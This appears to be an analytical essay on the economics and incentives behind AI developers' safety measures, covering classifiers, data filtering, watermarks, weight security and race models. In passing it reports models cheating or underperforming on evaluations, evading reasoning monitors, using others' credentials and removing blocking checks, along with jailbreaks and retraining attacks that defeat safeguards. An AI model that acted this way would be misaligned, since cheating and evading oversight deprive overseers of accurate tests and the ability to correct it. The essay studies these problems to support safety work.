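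Evaluation awareness can distort tests of how a model chooses to behave much more easily than tests of whether its safeguards can be broken. If a tester gets weapons instructions out of a model, the safeguards have failed, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

Capability tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is if it deliberately underperforms, or more capable than it is if it cheats. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models in an AI Security Institute study tried to cheat. But a developer that suspects its tests missed a danger has a reason to take more precautions, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025.

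The usual fallback is to monitor what models do in use, but this may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Doubt is therefore reasonable if a developer wants proof that a very capable model won't act against its operators, but much less so for tests of whether a model helps people make weapons.

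Even an accurate test needs a threshold, a result at which the developer must act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the subjects that need research, along with studies of how much a model helps an attacker. A developer can truthfully say that nobody knows the right threshold, but it can still set a provisional one, as several other developers have.

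*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, proposes a way to make results for biological safeguards comparable. Companies would use shared benchmarks, break the results down by type of biological risk, and state how often their safeguards block harmless requests. The report also recommends a separate assessment of each major way a company offers a model, which would show, for instance, whether a filter that works in a company's chatbot is missing from its paid service for programmers. It recommends stricter safeguards as a model becomes more helpful to an attacker, with special access for vetted scientists.

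GovAI also outlines "safeguard levels", combined ratings of whether a product's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. These ratings are far from ready, because current tests mostly cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. The other recommendations don't depend on them. For example, a company can publish how often its filter blocks legitimate biology work before the industry agrees on a rating system.

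### Protections that users can remove

The doubt is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it, and existing protections usually fail within a few hundred small adjustments to the model's weights. A developer that publishes its weights can reasonably expect refusal training to stop little more than casual misuse.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training text in two stages. A keyword search flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list about dangerous biology and cleared the rest, which made up more than 90%. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

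The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full text. To avoid testing for real weapons knowledge, they tested the models on related but harmless biology, and removed questions that other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone. The models trained on filtered text knew much less of this biology than those trained on the full text, and did no worse on unrelated subjects.

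To simulate an attacker, the team retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) from relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times better than models with protections added after ordinary training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the models.

The method has a serious gap. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. *Circuit breaking*, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, did stop models from using such passages. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text can also read it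 without a model's help, so the gap is less alarming for facts that are easy to look up.

The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through making a weapon. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix a model that already exists. It would probably work less well against hacking, because so much of what a hacker needs to know overlaps with ordinary programming.

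Later research suggests that developers can make unwanted knowledge still harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that pushed a model away from the unwanted material. To bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. The result comes from a one-billion-parameter model, with medical knowledge standing in for dangerous knowledge, so it may not carry over to a frontier model.

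Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and that ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. It also cites evidence that retraining Evo 2 on the missing genomes restores some risky abilities. For language models, it cites a 2026 study in which filtering worked better on larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

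Free classifiers are a less promising answer, at least for biology. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio tested six of them on 33 disguised dangerous tasks and 40 routine research tasks. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but also blocked 55% of the legitimate work. Nvidia's Nemotron let through 88% of the legitimate work but caught only 9% of the threats. Mistral's Shieldstral gave the dangerous tasks lower danger scores on average than the routine ones, so no cut-off could make it useful.

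Llama Guard 4 often seemed to catch threats by accident. Its category for weapons of mass destruction flagged legitimate research 34 times and real threats three times, and the model labeled many of the threats it caught as abuse of computer code. LatchBio concedes that the test tasks differ from what some of the classifiers were trained to detect, and it tested only one layer of what would normally be a larger system.

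A developer would therefore be right to doubt that a free, downloadable filter will protect it against biological misuse. Anthropic's classifiers did much better against requests for weapons information, so this doubt shouldn't extend to classifiers in general. However, in earlier work LatchBio found that the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than disguised dangerous ones.

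### What a sincere doubter would do

A developer that fears a danger but doubts that a measure would reduce it has good reason to test the measure, publish the results and try something else. If it does none of these, the doubt is more likely to be an excuse, or at least not the main reason the measure goes unused.

Anthropic attacked its own classifiers, published the weaknesses and built a replacement. It sells its models partly on their safety, so publicising the repair is good for business, but the early failures were real and a rival could have used them against the company.

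OpenAI has done much the same with its tests. It published the study showing that one test gave misleading results, and it is trying substitutes. It monitors how its staff use models, replays real conversations with new models, and gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Those agents found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked them. When GPT-6.2 proved less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, OpenAI reported the problem and partly fixed it.

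In November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let in four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

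Mistral built and released Shieldstral, as a company would if it wanted a better filter, but it published no results for major biological risks, and LatchBio had to find the weakness. xAI's record is also hard to explain by doubt that safeguards work. In expert-guided searches, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. Other kinds of attack worked about as well on Grok 4.5 as before, or better. The improvement in biology suggests that xAI can strengthen its safeguards when it tries, so it has little reason to think similar work on chemical weapons or hacking would fail.

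Outsiders have done much of the published testing on downloadable models. The *Deep Ignorance* team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and Glarou and Jaggi work at EPFL, a Swiss university. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering their training data, but no developer had said precisely what it removed or how it judged the results. These companies evidently think filtering is worth doing, but others can't learn much from their experience.

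There is less public evidence that DeepSeek and Z.ai doubted the measures, although either may have tested protections in private. A developer that thinks retraining would defeat any protection can test this before release. The retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors. Attacking a frontier model would take more computing power because it is far larger, but a company with the money to train one can also afford to run the attack and publish the result.

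## Direct cost, delay and lost users

A developer may believe the danger is real and trust a safeguard to work, but still find its *direct cost* too high. Direct cost, or *C* in the decision rule, is what a developer gives up by adopting a measure, even if every rival adopts it too. It includes computing power, staff, longer waits for users, a later release, refusals of harmless requests, and users who leave.

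The loss of users is the hardest part to classify. If a customer moves to a rival because it has no filter, the loss comes from competition, since it would stop if the rival added one. If the customer instead gives up on AI for that task, the loss is direct.

### What a misuse classifier costs to run

*Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's original 2025 paper by Sharma, Cunningham and colleagues, reported that two classifiers, one checking requests and one checking answers, increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Both figures are for a filter against chemical weapons only. A version that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. An early prototype, tuned to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44%.

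Paying almost a quarter more for every answer is a serious expense, and most of it went on checking harmless conversations. The successor of January 2026 avoids this by checking in two stages. First, a linear probe screens every exchange using activations that the main model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. Because a suspicious first score leads only to a second check, Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users. Only the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that reach the second stage might keep users waiting.

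Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a simple formula for the cost of such a system:

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage,

where *f* is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. Let the second stage cost 1 unit per exchange. In an intermediate version, the first stage was a small language model that cost about a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. In the final version the probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth as much, which matches the saving Anthropic measured between the two versions.

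The table shows how Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in their 2026 paper.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

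The paper's headline 40-fold cost reduction compares the last system with the second, the most expensive. Compared with the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of it came from newer models and better engineering rather than the two-stage design. An updated second-stage classifier alone cut the cost to a third.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing for Claude Opus 4.0, one of the company's larger models, and an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The computing figure is the more impressive claim. By the measure in the paper's table, the older system already refused only 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of *shadow deployment* on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a trial in which a system normally scores real traffic without acting on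 it.

The cost is higher than 1% for some models. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* says that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models, and that this reduces the company's margins.

Google DeepMind found a similar saving for hacking requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) notes that checking every request with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the running cost. In the paper's system, a probe decides the clear cases and refers only the uncertain ones to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination could make fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

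By early 2026, two companhad published designs that needed little extra computing, but six months later FAR.AI could still break the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply. An extra 1% or even 5% in computing can hardly explain why these models remained vulnerable, especially at Google, which was already running such probes. Google's filters may have covered too little, since Kramár and colleagues had studied only hacking and only the screening of requests.

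### Engineering time

A developer could reply that the main expense is skilled engineers' time, not computing. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's 2026 paper credits 14 of its 29 authors with work on infrastructure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment.

Probes are also harder to build and maintain than the formula suggests. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests often failed on very long ones, where a dangerous passage may be a tiny part of the text. Training on long requests would have cost over ten times as much, so they designed a probe that picks out the highest-scoring fragments of a text, which keeps harmless material from diluting the signal. Each probe also reads the activations of only one model, so a developer that frequently releases models has to keep training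 and checking new probes.

But these costs are small for a frontier developer. If all 29 authors had worked on nothing else for a year, at a hypothetical $1 million each, the work would have cost $29 million, while the largest developers spend billions on computing. Testing by outsiders can be even cheaper. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the contest where people spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking its early prototype. Later developers should also need less time than the first ones did, because the papers describe which designs failed.

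A shortage of good engineers is a better excuse for not having a filter than the cost of their salaries. The people who could build a classifier could also be improving the product, and a young company may have few of them. This could explain why a fast follower adopts a filter late or starts with a crude one. OpenAI's system, for example, begins with a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation is about biology. The shortage doesn't explain why a company would go years without an effective filter, and it explains very little at Google.

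### Harmless requests that a filter blocks

For the most capable models, blocking harmless requests may now be a bigger drawback of safeguards than the computing they need. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is far more than the 0.05% of queries on Sonnet 4.5, although a session can contain many queries and Fable's filters cover more subjects. The Fable figure also includes requests that Anthropic means to block.

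Biology was the worst affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The filter sends blocked queries to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer of these switches after rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so drug developers, who might pay well for the best model, can't use Fable for much of their work.

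Filters against hacking have a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests to attack a system closely resemble requests to defend one, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests. An imprecise filter would therefore annoy programmers.

A company can also face a backlash over how it introduces a filter. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic were among those who objected to hidden limits on Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. The company apologised and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

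A developer can reduce these losses by vetting customers. Anthropic now runs a verification programme that gives life scientists looser biology filters on several Claude models, though checking who people are takes staff time. None of these figures measure how many customers leave because of a filter. Users who get a weaker answer may rephrase the question instead of leaving.

### The watermark that OpenAI withheld

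A survey provides a figure for lost users in the case of OpenAI's text watermark. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among several likely next words, partly at random. A text watermark uses a secret key to steer those choices, which leaves a statistical pattern in text that still reads normally. Software with the key can detect the pattern if the passage is long enough.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text, which had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when given enough text. Staff had been arguing about the tool for roughly two years. In a 2023 OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

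Because the question assumed a rival without watermarks, the answers mostly measure competitive pressure. They don't show how many people would have used ChatGPT less if every chatbot marked its text. Some would have, such as students who wanted to hand in its essays as their own, but others would have had no better alternative. Survey answers about what people would do are also a poor guide to what they actually do.

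OpenAI also said it held back because people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and because the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. The doubt about effectiveness is fair if the aim is to catch organised propaganda, but weaker for catching students, many of whom wouldn't bother to disguise the text.

Google went ahead with its own watermark, SynthID, which it uses in Gemini, and has published the code for the text version. Its researchers compared watermarked and ordinary text across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that users rated the two about equally. The trial is good evidence that watermarking needn't make answers worse. But users were rating the answers, not the risk of getting caught, so the trial doesn't settle the question that worried OpenAI. That risk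 depends partly on who has access to the detector.

Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. Providers of systems already on the market got a few more months to comply. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, so providers don't necessarily have to use the kind of watermark that OpenAI built. But because the rule applies to every provider, it makes it harder for users to avoid marked text by switching services, which should reduce the loss that OpenAI's survey measured. Users can still run their own copy of an open-weight model and turn the watermark off.

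### Time for testing

Testing a model before release is expensive mainly because it delays sales. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation speeds up a test of thousands of questions, but it can't do much to shorten a study in which people spend weeks trying to complete a task with the model's help.

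Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $50 million a week. Eight more weeks of testing would postpone $400 million in revenue. If every rival tested for as long, many customers would keep paying for the older models and upgrade later, so the direct cost would be well below $400 million. The rest of the loss would come from rivals releasing first, and the people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition for the cuts to testing.

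Some developers have since accepted delays. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions a leading company that postponed a launch until it had stronger safeguards for biology and hacking. Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI also allow longer tests, though each new model won't necessarily be delayed that long.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on time with a less precise biology filter, accepting that it would wrongly block many requests. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. A developer that can't delay a release can therefore still launch the model with its riskiest subjects blocked.

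### Securing the weights

Protecting a model's weights against the most capable thieves is expensive, although companies don't publish what it would cost them. Specialists often use a RAND scale that runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Isolated machines and tighter limits on access make theft harder, but they also slow down researchers, who need to use the weights every day.

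*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* assessed the security of four developers in 2025 and judged SL3 appropriate for the models of the time, since criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Google DeepMind claimed only SL2. OpenAI didn't say which attackers it could stop, and the paper's guess was slightly above SL2. xAI claimed to be secure against any motivated attacker short of a state, which the paper called very implausible. Anthropic said it could stop organised criminals, but its standard didn't cover many insiders. It added that exception just before the standard took effect, presumably because it couldn't meet the stricter version.

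If direct cost explains why developers go without a measure, even the most careful ones should lack it or apply it only in part. Weight security fits this pattern. None of the four claimed to have SL5, and only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states. A developer without SL5 isn't leaving a known measure unused in the sense defined here, because no comparable developer has it. By contrast, some frontier developers pay for strong misuse classifiers while others with similar resources don't, so the explanation must be something that differs between the companies.

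### When other people bear the harm

Even a cheap safety measure can look expensive to a developer if most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone will use a developer's models to cause a $100 billion disaster, and a filter would halve that chance. The filter is then worth $50 million a year to society as a whole, but only $5 million to the developer if it would bear a tenth of the loss.

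| Filter's cost as a share of running costs | Yearly cost | Worth it for everyone? | Worth it for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | $474m | no | no |
| 5% | $100m | no | no |
| 1% | $20m | yes | no |
| 0.2% | $4m | yes | yes |

All of these amounts except the first three percentages are invented, and a higher chance of disaster would justify a more expensive filter. But they show how a large fall in price can make a filter worthwhile for the public without changing the developer's decision, even if every rival uses one. Liability law can shift some of the loss back to the developer.

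Amodei calls this a problem of *negative externalities*, the economists' term for costs that a business imposes on others, and argues that no single company can solve it voluntarily. Anthropic pays for its classifiers anyway, perhaps because it cares about the victims or because it values its reputation for safety at more than they cost. Companies have even less incentive to use watermarks, because the people who gain most from them are teachers and readers, who may not be customers.

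A filter that is too strict also harms people outside the company. If Fable 5 won't help with a drug project, Anthropic loses a fee, but patients may wait longer for a treatment. A developer that considers only its own finances could therefore do too little filtering to prevent rare disasters while still blocking too much useful research.

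## Competitive pressure

A developer is under *competitive pressure* (*R* in the decision rule) if it expects to lose customers, staff or investors to a less careful rival. If the developer would adopt a safety measure once comparable rivals did, with nothing else changed, then competitive pressure explains why it hasn't. This is true of the company in the invented example, which declines the measure only while its rivals do without it.

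### Two reasons to watch rivals

Developers watch rivals because they fear losing ground, or because they believe a safeguard is futile while an equally capable model without it is available. An attacker whom one model refuses can go to another. Futility lowers *e*, the share of the harm that the measure prevents, but does not change *R*.

Both reasons pass the counterfactual test, but they involve different rivals. A company fears losing ground only to developers that compete for its customers, whereas a single free model without a filter can make the company's filter futile even if no business would choose that model. If the three largest developers all added filters, they would have little reason to fear losing customers to each other over filtering, but any of them could still call its own filter pointless because such a free model was available.

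The two reasons also excuse skipping different measures. Futility is an argument for skipping misuse filters, but not for skipping tests of whether the developer's own model would evade human control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make that model any safer. Fear of losing ground can excuse skipping anything that delays a release or annoys users, including those tests.

### When trust is enough

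Game theorists describe this kind of situation with a table of payoffs. In the tables below, companies A and B each decide whether to adopt a measure. Each cell lists A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. The first table is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

| | B adopts | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A doesn't** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B adopts the safety measure, A gets 4 without it and 3 with it. If B doesn't adopt it, A gets 1 without it and 0 with it. A therefore does better without the measure whatever B does, and the same is true for B. As a result, neither adopts it and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both adopted it.

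The second table is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. The only change is that a lone non-adopter gets 2 instead of 4.

| | B adopts | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A doesn't** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 3*q* from adopting and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from holding out. Adopting is better when *q* is above one half, so A only has to think B is more likely than not to adopt. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding out gives 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, which is always 1 more than adopting. A therefore does better by holding out even if it is certain that B will adopt.

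Trust is harder to reach with more rivals. If a single holdout is enough to spoil the outcome, and a developer thinks each of five rivals has an independent 80% chance of adopting the safety measure, the chance that all five do is only 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%, just over the threshold.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate, meaning that they take adequate precautions while still competing on everything else. One condition is trust, and each of the other four changes a number in the table. The examples come from OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

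| Condition | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *q* rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | The 3 for mutual adoption rises | Early safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | The 0 for a lone adopter rises | Manufacturers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that kept using lead cost them little |
| Low advantage | The 4 for a lone non-adopter falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits almost nothing |
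| Shared downside | The 1 for mutual non-adoption falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body |

Lowering the advantage from 4 to 2 turns the first table into the second. If only the payoff for mutual non-adoption changes in the prisoner's dilemma, a company that trusts its rival to adopt the safety measure still does better by skipping it, however bad the shared disaster would be.

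Askell and her co-authors, all at OpenAI at the time, assume that whoever moves first gains at least a moderate advantage and that money spent on safety speeds up development less than money spent elsewhere. They admit that the first assumption may be false, since latecomers in many markets do better by copying the leader. They also treat companies as caring only about profit, though they don't believe this is true, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish one that cheats, which makes cooperation easier than in a single-round model.

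People often describe the race to build the most powerful AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that it becomes an assurance game if disaster is likely enough. Suppose nobody gains or loses if nobody builds. A lone builder gains *W* if it keeps control of its AI and loses *D* if it doesn't, and *P* is the probability of losing control. Building alone is worse than a joint pause when

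*P* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, *P* only has to exceed 10%, which is within the range Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given publicly. The rivals would then need a way to check on each other, but neither would want to cheat.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model of the race, a catastrophe harms every competitor no matter who causes it, so the harm cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy and deters nobody, however large it is. The two arguments seem to differ over whether a developer's restraint can prevent the disaster. If a joint pause is possible, fear of catastrophe supports it, but if somebody will certainly build the system, each developer may as well try to be first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the race itself partly creates this certainty, because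 when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race.

The essay's result does not apply directly to a biology filter on today's models, because it depends on the builder itself suffering the disaster, and most victims of misuse would be outsiders. A company that counts only its own losses could still face a prisoner's dilemma over filters, even if it faces an assurance game over superintelligence.

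### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins the race to build the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

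A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 minus its *enmity* if a rival's does. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by the size of the cut. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

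safety level = μ ÷ (enmity × *n*),

or complete safety if the answer is above 1. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and, more surprisingly, when they know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes very few if a rival is close behind. Later work qualifies this result. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites models in which a team that overestimates its rival takes more risk than it would with full information, and in which a team that learns it is far behind gives up, which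 lowers the risk.

The model assumes that there is one prize and that a team can trade safety directly for a better chance of winning it. If μ is large, shortcuts gain a team very little, so every team in the model takes full precautions. A filter that adds about 1% to computing costs is close to that case. The model therefore explains rushed testing better than it explains a missing filter, because thorough testing delays a release.

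*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger part of its share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

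They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain how company leaders can sincerely warn of disaster while racing towards it. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer because some of the extra money goes to safety, but above the critical number the effect on risk reverses.

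The result on the number of competitors depends on the model's assumptions. In Polborn's own earlier model, published in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. All players end up equally reckless, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of recklessness can last. The two models share an author but have opposite implications for whether a regulator should merge AI companies.

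Competition can make firms release products too early, but it can also make them wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now, or test it privately and release it later. If the first to release wins a larger share of the market, both may release too early. But if the products are so alike that one firm's launch would reveal whether both are safe, each may prefer to let the other take the risk. In this model, a premature race becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from racing to waiting too long. When the risk is higher still, neither would release early even without competition.

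Customers also punish some failures directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to make companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. But it argues that companies neglect rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their dangerous-capability tests. On this view, competition should strengthen measures that stop a model from deleting a customer's files and weaken those that customers never notice, such as dangerous-capability tests in biology.

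### Policies that depend on rivals

The best documentary evidence for competitive pressure is in the companies' own safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared a model's risks with those of other companies' models.

These clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company broadened this to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks with some version of the clause in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. Google DeepMind later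 removed a line saying that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted them, but it still says in its framework that some measures work only if the whole field applies them.

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, share information supporting its reasoning, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". This last condition would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful company, but not to that level.

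OpenAI and Anthropic justify their clauses mainly by arguing that their safeguards would do little to reduce the risk in such a case. Anthropic wrote that its contribution to the risk would be small, and OpenAI wrote that a careless rival would limit how much its safeguards could achieve. No company says openly in its framework that strict safeguards would put it at a disadvantage, though Williams and colleagues think companies may worry about that too.

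The futility argument is weaker than it sounds because it holds only if attackers know which model is unprotected and can easily switch to it. Many people use the best-known chatbot, and running an open-weight model takes some skill and computing power. The argument also assumes that a second unprotected model gives attackers nothing new, but they may be able to combine two models with different strengths. The argument fails almost completely for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, the harm grows with the number of people using such chatbots, whichever company made them. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

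The company must also judge its rival's safeguards from outside, when it often can't tell how well its own work. Small exceptions also add up. If ten developers in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk as negligible, the total rises by 63%. Williams and colleagues also warn about legal liability, using a hypothetical asbestos case in which a man worked in five mines and exposure at any two was enough to cause his disease. No single mine could have prevented the disease by taking precautions, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

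GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and made a pause depend on whether Anthropic had a significant lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the change to TIME by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

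This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that, when all competitors know each other's positions, the leader will be as careful as its lead allows. Under the rule, two companies that were level would each conclude that they had no significant lead, so neither would pause. The model also predicts that the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics objected that Anthropic had changed what it had promised. One commenter argued that a promise conditional on equivalent policies elsewhere is drastically different from an unconditional one, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start. That complaint about candour is fair, but the change was embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety, and the fact that Anthropic made it anyway makes it more credible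 that competition was the real reason.

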